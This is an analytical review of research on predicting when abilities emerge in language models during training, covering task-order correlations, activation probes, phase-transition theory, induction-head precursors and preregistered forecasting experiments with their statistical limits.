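If every model learned its skills in the same order, a developer could use the skills a model already has to judge which it will learn next. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call this idea the implicit curriculum. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running" or putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones ("run" to "RUNNING"). They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

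The team ranked the tasks by when each model's accuracy passed 80%, then computed the correlation between the two rankings for each of the 45 pairs of models. The correlation averaged 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64. The models came from four families trained on different data, so the agreement isn't specific to one training recipe. Composite tasks also tended to emerge no earlier than either of their components, which was true in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases the composite came before one component, and in 3 it came before both.

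The agreement depends on the definition of emergence. When the team defined emergence by a fraction of each model's own best score instead of a fixed pass mark, the average correlation fell to about 0.5, and for one pair of models it was under 0.1. The team explains, plausibly, that a weak model can reach half of its own low maximum without being able to do the task.

Two features of the calculation probably also raise the 0.81. Tasks that a model never learned all tie for last place, so two models that fail the same tasks agree on where those tasks rank. The tasks also range from copying letters to logic puzzles, and Billa's results show that a split between easy and hard tasks can greatly raise a correlation even when the order within each group is poor.

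None of this uses an internal signal. The second half of the study does. For each task, Liu, Sun and colleagues averaged the model's activations over prompts it had answered correctly, which gives a list of numbers called a function vector. They then set one composite task aside and predicted its whole accuracy curve from those of the other tasks, giving more influence to tasks with similar vectors. Their method, kernel ridge regression, amounts to

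predicted accuracy at step *t* = *w*₁*a*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*a*₂(*t*) + …,

where *a*₁(*t*) is the accuracy on the first of the other tasks at the same step, and the weights *w* depend only on the vectors.

Across nine models, the average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84. This is a held-out test, because the accuracy curve being predicted played no part in setting the weights. But the team held out tasks, not runs or later periods of training. To predict the missing accuracy at 400 billion tokens, the method needs the accuracy on all the other tasks at 400 billion tokens. It can save a developer from running one more test, but it doesn't forecast accuracy later in training.

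Another problem is that the function vector can't give a warning for a task the model still gets entirely wrong, because it is computed only from prompts the model answered correctly. The team also dropped tasks whose accuracy barely changed during training, mostly reversal tasks that stayed at zero, but a test for false alarms would have needed them.

The R² figures are weaker evidence of accurate prediction than they look, because R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves. A prediction with the right shape at the wrong height can still score 1, and any two curves that rise during training tend to correlate. When the team predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone, R² for Pythia-410M rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.72, while the average error grew from 20 percentage points to 30. A better test of the internal information would compare predictions that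 use it with the plain average of the other tasks' curves.

### Probes that estimate benchmark scores

To track a model's progress on difficult benchmarks, a developer has to have it write thousands of long answers at each checkpoint. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, replaced that step with a probe. The probe is a small transformer that takes the activations from every layer of the main model while that model processes a question, and estimates the probability that it would answer correctly. To train the probe, the team used one checkpoint to generate up to eight answers to each of several thousand questions and recorded how often the model was right.

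On OLMo-3 7B, the probe cut the time needed to evaluate a checkpoint from about 47 minutes to 3, after about eight hours of preparation. The team scored it with AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a higher estimate to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and general knowledge, while a linear probe and a prediction from the model's loss on the question both scored 0.58.

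The team also trained the probe at one checkpoint and applied it to later ones. A probe trained at step 200,000 scored 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the last checkpoint of pretraining. The probe estimates a checkpoint's score from that checkpoint's own activations, so at step 200,000 it can't estimate the score at step 1,400,000. The paper still describes this as forecasting the performance of future checkpoints.

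This is still a held-out test, on new questions and later checkpoints from the same run, and it shows that a probe can keep working as the model changes. A monitor that needed retraining at every checkpoint would be much less practical. But the test mainly measures how well the probe ranks questions. Difficult questions tend to stay difficult throughout training, so a probe can rank them well without detecting that the model has improved.

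The size of the errors suggests that this happens. On Apertus-8B, another open model, the squared error of a probe trained at step 400,000 rose from 0.080 on its own checkpoint to 0.138 on the last one, although its AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.74. (A probe trained on the last checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from the probe being out of date.)

Liu, Lun and colleagues also damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights. With the stronger noise, the model's actual average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%, less than a third of the actual drop. Its AUROC stayed at 0.76. The team didn't test a sudden gain in capability, but if the probe responded as weakly to one, it would miss much of the gain even as it happened.

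### The limits of public checkpoint suites

Public suites make these comparisons cheap because someone else has already paid to train the models and store the checkpoints. But most suites contain only one run for each combination of model size, data and training settings. With one run, researchers can't tell whether a signal tracks the ability or just the amount of training.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured the previous-token head, the early part of the induction circuit, in five Pythia models. In all five, the ability to copy a repeated random sequence jumped at about 2.1 billion tokens into training, and the previous-token head had formed by the checkpoint before. But because the jump came at the same point in every model, always predicting it at 2.1 billion tokens would have been just as accurate. We therefore can't tell from these models whether the head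 carries any information about when a particular run will change.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used an extended set of Pythia checkpoints with ten random seeds for each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They looked for the first checkpoint at which a model's top guess completed a repeated pattern correctly. Models of the same size reached that point at different times, and at the smaller sizes some never reached it. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The runs that never reached it could be useful for measuring false alarms.

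Coarse spacing between checkpoints blurs the timing further. Pythia's checkpoints come at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then at step 1,000 and every 1,000 steps after that. The jump that Howe saw falls between steps 512 and 1,000, so the five models could have changed hundreds of steps apart and the record would look the same. The implicit curriculum study has about 20 checkpoints per model, which puts them roughly 50 billion tokens apart for the models followed over a trillion tokens. Two abilities that emerge between the same two checkpoints appear simultaneous, and so do a signal and the capability gain it is supposed to predict.

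The outcomes are also public, so a test is retrospective unless the researcher fixes the rule before looking at them. Howe set thresholds for the previous-token head and for copying, registered three predictions, and then tested them on OLMo-1 and OLMo-2, two model families the project had not examined before. All three predictions held in both families. In OLMo-2, the head had formed by 1 billion tokens, but the model couldn't yet copy. It could by the next public checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens.

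That is good held-out evidence for the order of the two changes, but it gives almost no information about the lead time, which could be anything up to about 21 billion tokens. This case also shows why it is difficult to fix definitions early. Howe first defined the event in Pythia as reaching half of a run's maximum score, but had to replace that definition because one extreme value late in training distorted it.

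With more runs, researchers could also test whether a signal adds information beyond the record of earlier models. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) does this for post-training, the stage after pretraining, with 8 runs from one base model and 10 from another. The study held out each run in turn and predicted which problems the model would get better at. A single checkpoint from a different family of runs predicted this better than the best signal available from the base model in all 8 runs from the first base model and 9 of the 10 from the second. Earlier models could also predict better than an internal signal in pretraining, since Liu, Sun and colleagues found that models learn many skills in much the same order.

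The abilities tested are far from those a developer would most want advance warning of. Copying, plurals, single-word translation and short sums have clear right answers and appear early enough for small open models to learn them. The probe study used harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics and graduate-level science, but it estimated current scores and did not forecast new abilities. The hardest ability in the studies relevant to forecasting was solving ordering puzzles, tested in Pythia-2.8B. The only evidence that an internal signal came before this ability is a collapse that also occurred in a smaller model that never learned to solve the puzzles.

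## What theory says about whether warning signs should exist

A search through saved checkpoints may find no reliable precursor because the researchers measured the wrong thing or because none existed. In physics, some abrupt changes in matter follow a period of growing fluctuations, while others happen without one. Theorists disagree about which kind resembles a neural network gaining an ability.

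### First-order and second-order transitions

As an iron magnet heats up, its magnetisation shrinks smoothly, reaching zero at about 770 °C. Water at sea level stays liquid up to 100 °C and then turns into steam, which is more than a thousand times less dense. Physicists call the magnet's change second-order, or continuous, and the water's change first-order, or discontinuous.

The standard way to picture the difference is a ball that settles at the lowest point of a landscape while noise jostles it. Its position *m* stands for whatever distinguishes the two states, such as the magnetisation. Near a second-order transition the height of the landscape is roughly

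*S*(*m*) = (*r*/2)*m*² + (*u*/4)*m*⁴, with *u* positive,

and *r* falls as the temperature or some other outside condition changes. While *r* is positive, the lowest point is at *m* = 0. Once *r* is negative, the lowest points are at ±√(−*r*/*u*), which move away from zero gradually. Because *r* is also the curvature at *m* = 0, the valley is almost flat just before the transition, and the same noise moves the ball further. The variance of its position is proportional to 1/*r*, so it grows a hundredfold as *r* falls from 1 to 0.01. That growth is the warning sign.

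A first-order transition needs a landscape with two valleys, such as

*S*(*m*) = (*r*/2)*m*² − (*w*/4)*m*⁴ + (*v*/6)*m*⁶, with *w* and *v* positive.

As *r* falls, a valley forms away from zero, and it becomes deeper than the one at zero when *r* drops below 3*w*²/(16*v*). The curvature at *m* = 0 is still positive at that point. If the ball always sits in the deepest valley, it jumps then, with no unusual fluctuations beforehand.

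### A theory in which copying starts without warning

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) applied this picture to the previous-token head, the earlier of the two attention heads behind induction. The paper studied a network with one layer and one head, trained to output the previous token at each position. Two numbers describe how strongly the head attends to all positions equally and how strongly it attends to the previous one. The landscape is the negative logarithm of a Bayesian posterior, so attention patterns that fit the training data with small weights lie low. Changing the number of training sequences reshapes the landscape.

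In Lavie and colleagues' analysis, whether a transition has warning signs depends on the type of attention. Standard transformers use softmax attention, which turns a head's raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1. At around 300 training sequences, the softmax head jumped from uniform attention to copying, and the loss dropped. Linear attention leaves out the softmax step. With more data, a linear head went through a second-order transition to uniform attention, then shifted gradually towards copying. Growing fluctuations should precede a second-order transition. Networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, closely matched the predictions for both types of attention. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition gives "no precursor signal" and that nobody could predict it from observable quantities.

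That conclusion comes from a setting very different from pretraining. The theory assumes an extremely wide network, strong noise and tokens drawn independently at random, and it lets each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones. The experiments used sequences of a few dozen tokens and small vocabularies. A language model has many layers and heads, and it has to learn that copying is useful while learning everything else in its data.

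The transition also occurs as the amount of data increases, not as training proceeds. Each point on the team's curves is a separate network trained on its own data set. The result therefore means that a network trained on 290 sequences shows no sign that one trained on 310 would copy. A developer, however, watches a single network as it trains. A softmax network given 800 sequences ends up copying, but the theory doesn't describe what an observer would see during its training.

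Even if the result carried over to training time, it would apply to the formation of the previous-token head, which is the precursor of the induction head. The previous-token head could form without warning and still be a warning sign for the induction head.

### Abrupt shifts that do give warning

A warning can precede a sudden jump. Ecologists look for rising variance before abrupt collapses, and the usual theory behind this is a saddle-node bifurcation, in which the system's valley becomes shallower and then disappears. If *S*(*m*) has two valleys and the ball stays in the one at zero after the other has become deeper, *r* keeps falling and the fluctuations grow just as they do before a second-order transition, but the jump that follows is still abrupt. Lavie and colleagues' calculation excludes this case because it always places the network in the deepest valley. Training moves the weights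 in small steps, so a real network might stay in the shallower valley for a while.

Noise can also push a system into a new state before it reaches the threshold. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) notes that a purely noise-driven jump involves no approach to a bifurcation, so researchers dispute whether warning signs are useful for it. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) notes that the expected wait for a noise-driven jump shrinks as the threshold gets closer, which leaves less time to measure the fluctuations. Even the general theory of tipping points therefore does not guarantee a warning in every case. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists both shifts without detectable warning and warnings without a shift.

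Nobody knows which of these cases describes a language model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a caution from Bahri and colleagues that training happens far from equilibrium, so "phase transition" is a metaphor here. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* found that two internal measures jumped together between steps 256 and 512 in Pythia-1.4B, and interprets this as a phase transition. But the study sampled only 19 checkpoints over the whole of training, and a fast continuous change between two of them would look the same.

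### Spectral warning signs

If a network does approach a loss of stability, the growing fluctuations should appear in its internal measurements. Hennick and Corlouer (2026), in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, looked for them in the spectrum of a matrix, the set of eigenvalues that describes how strongly the matrix stretches along each of its main directions. They used the spectrum to derive a kind of heat capacity. In physics, heat capacity reflects the size of energy fluctuations and peaks near a second-order transition. They applied the indicator to four kinds of transition but, as Howe points out, did not report a lead time, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with simpler signals.

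A spectral probe that Howe tested shows why those numbers matter. The probe needed no labels and gave a lead of 34,200 steps on small networks that show grokking. In a preregistered confirmation test, however, it raised false alarms on new runs that never gained the ability. Within individual runs, it responded mostly to changes the experimenter had made to the training.

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a spectral signal with an explicit threshold. A clustering program fits several round clusters to the network's activations without affecting its training, and β measures how tight those clusters are. At first the clusters all sit on top of one another. Yang shows that this arrangement becomes unstable when β exceeds

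β_c = 1/λ_max,

where λ_max is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. Beyond that point the separation between clusters, ε, follows

dε/d*t* = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise.

Growth starts at the noise level and is slow while β is only just above β_c, so a visible change can come long after β crosses the threshold. In a grokking experiment, β crossed β_c within about 40 steps, and by step 100 the signal was about 8,400 steps ahead of any change in test accuracy.

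The length of that lead is little help in predicting when the ability will arrive. Yang found that the wait varied with weight decay to the power −1.23, so halving the weight decay would make it about 2.3 times as long. With no weight decay, none of three runs generalised. On Yang's account, the clusters become unstable in such runs too, so the signal would be a false alarm. Like the collapse in effective rank, this signal may come so early that it would precede almost any other change in the model.

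### Jumps built from gradual parts

A jump can also come from parts that each develop gradually, if the ability depends on their product. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, illustrate this with a toy model that must learn three vectors whose product matches a target. Suppose we replace the vectors with three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, which all start at 0.1 and should multiply to 1. Training raises *a* at a rate proportional to *bc*(1 − *abc*), which is about 0.01 at the start and 0.22 once all three have reached 0.5. When each has tripled to 0.3, the squared error has fallen by only 5%. If we instead hold *b* and *c* at 1 from the start, *a* closes a fixed fraction of its remaining gap at each step, so there is no plateau.

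The team tested the idea on a two-layer transformer. Each input showed two images with labels, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and the model had to give the matching label. The labels changed from one input to the next, so the model couldn't memorise them. For a long time it guessed between the two labels shown and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose to 99.99%.

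Singh and colleagues looked for the parts by fixing chosen activations at their ideal values throughout training, which they call clamping. Clamping the first layer's entire contribution shortened the jump from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When they also clamped the matching of images, the model only had to learn to copy the label to its output, and the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that three parts interact: the previous-token head, the matching step and the copying step. Which part delays the jump depends on the data, since more image classes slowed the matching and more labels slowed the copying. A monitor that tracked only one part could therefore miss the one delaying the ability.

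Singh and colleagues attribute the jump to the three parts multiplying. Barez and colleagues instead describe it as the aggregate effect of many heads developing gradually. Singh and colleagues found that the heads' contributions largely add up, but a sum of gradual curves is still gradual, so it would not explain the jump.

The smooth curves all come from altered runs, where the researchers supplied the missing parts ready-made. In the ordinary run, the heads' induction scores rose during the jump. The experiment therefore shows that some parts develop gradually, but not that an observer could have seen them early. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) does report that in ordinary training, attention heads settle into their roles first, then a measure of synergy changes, and then the loss drops. Most of its results come from a single random seed.

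Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, argues that partial progress does not help with the last step. On this view, the remaining parts of a circuit must all line up in a single random attempt, and lining up all but one achieves nothing. The rate of success is proportional to *e*^(−β*K*), where *K* is the number of missing parts and β sets how much each missing part lowers the rate. In one experiment, a five-part circuit missing three parts took only 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to form as a three-part circuit missing three. In Pythia models, disabling one part of a working circuit left a median of 17% of the ability, well below the 50% to 83% that partial credit would predict.

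If nothing else changes, a wait of this kind is memoryless, so the expected remaining time is the same after 10,000 steps as it was at the start. Barak and colleagues' million parity runs are evidence against a purely memoryless wait, since none of them succeeded almost at once. Dong still treats the timing as at least partly predictable, because some parts are useful on their own and form early, and each part that forms raises the rate. Dong fitted constants to five Pythia models, froze them, and used a precursor to estimate when the ability appeared in six other models, with a median error of 5%. The physical derivation depends on an assumption about how thoroughly training explores its current state, which Dong acknowledges is unproved.

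### Random before the run, readable during it

In the ten-seed Pythia experiment by Baherwani and colleagues, models with the same design gained the same ability at different times or not at all, which suggests that randomness affects whether and when an ability appears. To test what was missing just before the ability appeared, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that answered a prompt correctly into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the gap between the two checkpoints in the probability of the right answer. Copying patterns from more heads recovered more of the gap, so no single head was responsible.

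The earlier model therefore already had most of what it needed, but not the right attention patterns. This is less useful as a warning than it sounds, because the patterns came from a checkpoint up to 1,000 steps later and the team chose the heads whose patterns helped most on that prompt. They tried the patterns only in the checkpoint immediately before that one, so we don't know how long the rest of the model had been in place.

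Chance can also decide whether an ability appears. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, re-randomised the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and continued training them. When 10% of the data came from a multiple-choice exam, some copies never learned to answer in the right format and scored near zero, while others scored 25% (the level of random guessing) or more. The split remained when the team measured loss instead of accuracy. With more than 20% exam data, all 80 copies learned the format. The best forecast for a borderline ability before a training run may therefore be a probability that it will appear.

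The timing can still become predictable once training has begun. Suppose an ability needs part A, which forms at a random point between steps 2,000 and 20,000, and part B, which forms 1,000 to 1,500 steps after A. Before the run, we can predict only that the ability will arrive between steps 3,000 and 21,500. Once A has formed, we can narrow that range to 500 steps. If B instead took anywhere from 1,000 to 15,000 steps, seeing A would help much less. A precursor is therefore useful for predicting timing only if most of the randomness comes before it.

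The randomness may also be modest. Thirty of Howe's small models trained with identical settings learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a forecast of step 6,525 for every run would have been off by at most 875 steps. In such a case, an internal signal can add little to a forecast of the timing, although it might still show which runs will never gain the ability.

### An experiment that would separate the views

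Researchers could test these views by taking a checkpoint from the plateau, making 20 copies, and continuing to train each on the same kind of data in a different random order. They would then compare the spread of arrival times among the copies with the spread among 20 runs started from different seeds.

If the copies gain the ability at nearly the same step while the separate runs scatter, the timing was already set at the checkpoint, and an internal signal could in principle reveal it. If the copies scatter as widely as the separate runs, no measurement of that checkpoint could have predicted the timing, because all 20 copies started from it. Repeating the test at successive checkpoints would show when the timing becomes fixed, and so how much lead time any internal signal could give.

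Measurements inside the copies would further distinguish the theories. If the network is losing stability, the copies' internal measurements should spread further apart as the jump approaches. If gradual parts are building up, the measurements should rise together while accuracy stays flat. If the jump has no precursor, a copy that is about to gain the ability should look the same inside as one that won't gain it for another 10,000 steps.

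## Forecasts fixed in advance in small models

Howe's study, released in September 2026, is the clearest prospective test of an internal signal so far. Howe wrote down forecasting rules for small transformers, then trained new networks to see whether the rules held. Of two earlier projects, one predicted whether a network would gain an ability and the other predicted when, but neither made a forecast for a particular run in progress.

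### Two earlier predictions

Grokking can take so long that researchers would like to know early whether a run is worth continuing. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97, using many combinations of learning rate (the size of each training step) and weight decay. They noticed that the loss tended to oscillate early in the runs that later generalised. To measure these oscillations, they took the first 400 steps of the loss curve, removed the slow trend, and added up the energy of the oscillations that remained. A map of this energy across the settings resembled a map of the networks' accuracy at step 10,000.

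The evidence is the resemblance between the two maps. The team didn't set an alarm threshold or count right and wrong predictions, and it noted that high learning rates can increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. The signal also comes from the training loss, so it isn't internal. It is hard to say which runs count as negatives, because a network that hasn't generalised by step 10,000 might still do so at step 30,000.

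Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predicted timing from the training settings alone. They fitted the equation

*U* = *e*^13.26 / (*B*^0.37 *C*^0.62),

where *U* is the number of training steps before induction heads start to form, *B* is the number of passages the model processes in each step, and *C* is the length of a passage in tokens. Pythia's settings, 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, give about 400 steps. Model size made no significant difference, so the answer is the same for every Pythia model.

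Across 35 models with up to 7 billion parameters, the predicted and observed times correlated at 0.986. When the team fitted the equation to four fifths of the models, its R² on the rest was mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. These results are good evidence that the settings largely determine the timing. But the equation leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all the models the team trained itself. It also predicts the same time for all runs with the same settings. In six settings that the team repeated with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the timing was roughly 2% to 16%.

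Aoyama and colleagues also found that some data can't produce induction heads. They trained 60 models on artificial text, varying how often a token recurred in a passage and how reliably the same token followed it. They fitted a boundary below which the heads failed to form. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, the same token had to follow about 37% of the time to reach that boundary. Researchers can therefore create a blocked run by removing repetition from the data.

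### Thirty seeds and fifteen blocked runs

Howe set out to predict the variation between seeds that the equation leaves unexplained. In the main experiment, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed. They learned an invented language in which the current token sets the odds for the next one and stretches of text sometimes repeat. In a first design, the networks could copy from a fixed number of positions back without learning induction, so Howe varied the distance between a stretch and its repeat.

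The emergence event was a copying advantage of at least 2 nats at two evaluations in a row. A nat is the unit of loss calculated with natural logarithms, and an advantage of 2 nats means the network gives the right token about 7.4 times as much probability when it has seen the sequence earlier. The alarm went off when a previous-token head in the first layer reached a score of 0.10. Howe also trained 15 blocked runs. Ten used the same language without the repeats, and five used one-layer networks, which can't build an induction circuit.

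The order of the alarms closely matched the order of the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarms came a median of 975 steps before the events, about 15% of the time it took to learn to copy. In the ten blocked runs without repeats, the head's score never rose above 0.061, and none of the 15 blocked runs triggered an alarm.

Howe compared this with the best alarm that the training loss could give, with the alarm's threshold chosen in hindsight. The loss alarm also had a rank correlation of 0.977, but its median lead was only 50 steps, and in at least one run it came after the event. It ranked the runs well because it detected copying as it began. Early signs of partial copying in the outputs had a correlation of −0.03 with the timing, so a smoother behavioural score didn't help either.

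Howe had registered rank correlation as the only measure for this comparison, and the internal signal did not beat the loss on it. Howe reports this and argues that a forecast needs two scores, one for ranking and one for lead time. The correction is sensible, but the internal signal's advantage over the loss now rests on a measure that Howe chose for the comparison after seeing the results.

The 975-step figure also comes from these 30 runs, so it isn't a prospective result. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a margin of error around it, giving a forecast interval 300 steps wide. The interval contained the event in all of the other 15 runs. The 30 events were spread over 1,750 steps, so the alarm narrowed the range to about a sixth of that. But Howe already had the results of all 30 runs, so this was a held-out test.

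### Three blind tests

For the prospective tests, Howe fixed and recorded the rule before training any of the test networks. It predicted that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm. The first test used a wider network and a language with less repetition, and all ten events fell inside their predicted intervals. The second used the original network and a new language of the same kind as the original, and nine of ten events fell inside. Each test also included three blocked runs, none of which raised an alarm.

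Howe then studied what determined the gap between alarm and event, and found that the rule was less general than it had appeared in the first two tests. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Either change would lengthen a gap of 975 steps to more than 2,200, far outside the frozen interval. The first two tests had happened to change settings that did not affect the overall pace of learning.

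However, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the time to the event. Across 80 runs the median fraction was 0.843, with a range of 0.739 to 0.898. Howe found this pattern by looking back, then froze a new rule based on it and tested it on fresh runs. It predicts that the event will come at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step of the alarm. For an alarm at step 5,000, the interval runs from

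1.11 × 5,000 = 5,550 to 1.36 × 5,000 = 6,800,

and the central estimate, at 1.19 times, is step 5,950. The third blind test used a learning rate that Howe had not tried before. All five events fell inside their intervals, at 1.16 to 1.23 times the alarm step, and the new blocked runs raised no alarms.

This test was easier to pass, because the interval is wide enough to cover all 80 earlier runs. At step 5,000 it spans 1,250 steps, about four times as wide as the first rule's interval. In the original experiment, where all the events fell within 1,750 steps of one another, a developer could have forecast nearly as well by looking up when earlier runs had learned to copy. The new rule is more useful after a change of settings, when the timing of earlier runs is no longer a guide to new ones.

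Nobody knows why the fraction is near 0.84. Part of the answer may be that a lower learning rate slows all of training by the same factor, which would keep the ratio between any two milestones the same. Grokking seems to follow a different pattern. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which the curvature of the loss rose 600 to 1,600 steps before the network generalised. This lead time grew in proportion to the time to grokking raised to the power 1.27, whereas a constant fraction would require a power of 1. A network that took ten times as long to grok would therefore have about 19 times the lead time.

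### A language built to cause false alarms

The blocked runs in the first experiment turned out to be easy cases because the previous-token head did not form in them. Howe had predicted that it would form anyway and set off false alarms. But in the experiment's language the next token depends only on the current one, so a network with no repeats to copy gains nothing by looking at the token before.

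Howe therefore designed a "trap" language in which each token helps determine the odds of the next, so a previous-token head is useful even if the text never repeats. Howe registered the prediction that the simple alarm would now fail, then trained ten blocked runs. The alarm went off in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, although none of these networks could learn to copy.

The blocked run was hard to design. Howe first tried a language that the networks couldn't learn, so training didn't favor forming the head. Another language included so much else to learn that copying didn't appear before training ended. To test a monitor on this kind of run, a researcher has to understand the precursor well enough to know what else it could be useful for.

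A combined rule raises an alarm only if the head has formed and the outputs show early signs of copying at the same evaluation. Neither signal was reliable on its own in the trap language, since the behavioural signal also gave brief false alarms in two of ten runs. The combined rule raised none in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where copying could develop, its alarms came in exactly the same order as the events, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

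This result is weaker evidence for internal signals than it first appears, because half of the combined rule is behavioural. If the alarm came about 84% of the way to the event, as usual, a lead of 1,900 steps puts it at around step 10,000. In the blocked runs, the head had already formed by step 4,400. If it formed about as early in the runs that learned to copy, the behavioural half of the rule set the timing, and the head only prevented some of the false alarms.

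### How much a perfect score shows

Counting every experiment, the combined rule raised no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. That doesn't mean its false-alarm rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that 33 independent runs all stay silent is (1 − *p*)^33. Setting this equal to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/33) ≈ 0.087.

If the true failure rate were higher than about 9%, a perfect record would have had less than a 5% chance. We can therefore rule out rates above that with 95% confidence, but we can't rule out a rate of, say, 6%. When there are no failures in *n* runs, 3/*n* gives roughly the same bound.

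The same reasoning gives a lower bound on how often a forecast interval contains the event. A rule that is right 74% of the time has a 5% chance of being right ten times out of ten.

| Result | Observed | One-sided 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| First blind test, events inside the interval | 10 of 10 | At least 74% |
| Second blind test | 9 of 10 | At least 61% |
| Third blind test, new rule | 5 of 5 | At least 55% |
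| False alarms, combined rule, all blocked runs | 0 of 33 | At most 9% |
| False alarms, combined rule, trap language only | 0 of 10 | At most 26% |
| False alarms, simple rule, trap language only | 10 of 10 | At least 74% |

The first two blind tests used the same rule, so it is reasonable to pool them. Together they give 19 successes out of 20, which puts a lower bound of 78% on the success rate. This is compatible with the 90% that Howe's intervals were meant to achieve, but doesn't establish it. Showing that a rule is right at least 90% of the time takes 29 successes in a row, and showing that its false-alarm rate is below 1% takes about 300 blocked runs with no alarm.

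Pooling the blocked runs is harder to justify. In most of them, nothing caused the previous-token head to form, so even the simple alarm didn't go off. Only the ten trap runs tested the combined rule, and on their own they are consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 26%. These bounds also apply only to further runs of the same kind, not to a language with a different trap, let alone a model trained on ordinary text.

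### Failures in the grokking experiments

Howe developed the scoring method on 466 existing grokking runs, some on modular arithmetic and some on images of handwritten digits. Many came from experiments that deliberately changed when the network generalised. In one, reported in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), Howe added a training term that pushed the network to represent certain pairs of numbers alike. Grouping pairs by their correct sum sped up grokking, while grouping them at random prevented it. Keeping the norm of the weights (their overall size) low made the network grok a median of 8.6 times faster.

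An alarm that combined several measurements did well at first. On held-out runs, its median lead was 10,400 steps, 60% of the delay before generalisation, and it raised no false alarms on blocked runs. On fresh runs with predictions registered in advance, its median lead was 18,000 steps, exceeding the pass mark of 5,200.

The same kind of alarm failed when Howe fitted it only to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with altered training. It relied partly on the norm of the weights to avoid false alarms. In the altered runs, networks generalised even though the norm stayed at levels where ordinary networks never do. An alarm based on the norm alone had a median lead of zero. A simpler probe, which checked only for the structure needed to solve the task, still gave leads of 4,400 to 16,400 steps, but it was prone to false alarms elsewhere. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because checks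 that prevent false alarms in familiar conditions can also suppress correct alarms when the training method changes.

Howe recovered a lead of 12,400 steps by combining the probe with a range for the norm that came from earlier work on how grokking happens, rather than from fitting the data. Fitted thresholds did not transfer between arithmetic and digit images in either direction. In the arithmetic runs, no alarm could keep its false-alarm rate down to 5%, because some blocked networks showed more apparent progress than successful networks did just before generalising.

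The label-free spectral probe had the longest lead and passed a round of validation on existing runs, but it failed on new runs. Without the final registered test, it would probably have been the study's most striking result.

### How far to trust the study

Howe worked alone and recorded each plan and result as a dated entry in Howe's own public code repository. This is much better than no record, but an author controls the dates in such a repository, and no outside body held the predictions. An outsider also could not tell whether Howe had tried a test privately before registering it, which would be easy with networks this small. There is no sign that Howe did so, and the long list of published failures is evidence against it. Registering the plans with a third party would let readers verify the dates, but it would not rule out private trials.

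A bigger limitation is that the blind tests covered only one ability, induction, in two-layer networks trained on invented languages. Induction is also an unusually favourable case, because it appears early and reliably in language models and researchers had known its precursor since 2022. Howe acknowledges that most of the capabilities developers worry about have no known precursor, and that a frontier developer typically has one run and no blocked version of it. All of Howe's runs fitted on a single consumer graphics card, but thirty copies of a frontier run would be far too expensive.

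In November 2026, two months after the release of Howe's study, Barez and colleagues still described prospective forecasting of "broader capability transitions relevant to AI safety" as underdeveloped. Howe's results don't contradict this. They show that a forecast fixed in advance from an internal signal can hold up, at least for copying in a toy model, but also that a promising signal can easily fail the same kind of test.

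Howe released the code and data, so repeating the experiments would take few resources, but nobody appears to have published a replication or critique yet. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, cites the study in one sentence as an example of the same approach to registering predictions. Wilam tested a much larger model, OpenCoder-1.5B, which was trained on real code. The model's checkpoints already existed, but Wilam fixed nine predictions before reading the checkpoints, so the test counts as held-out.

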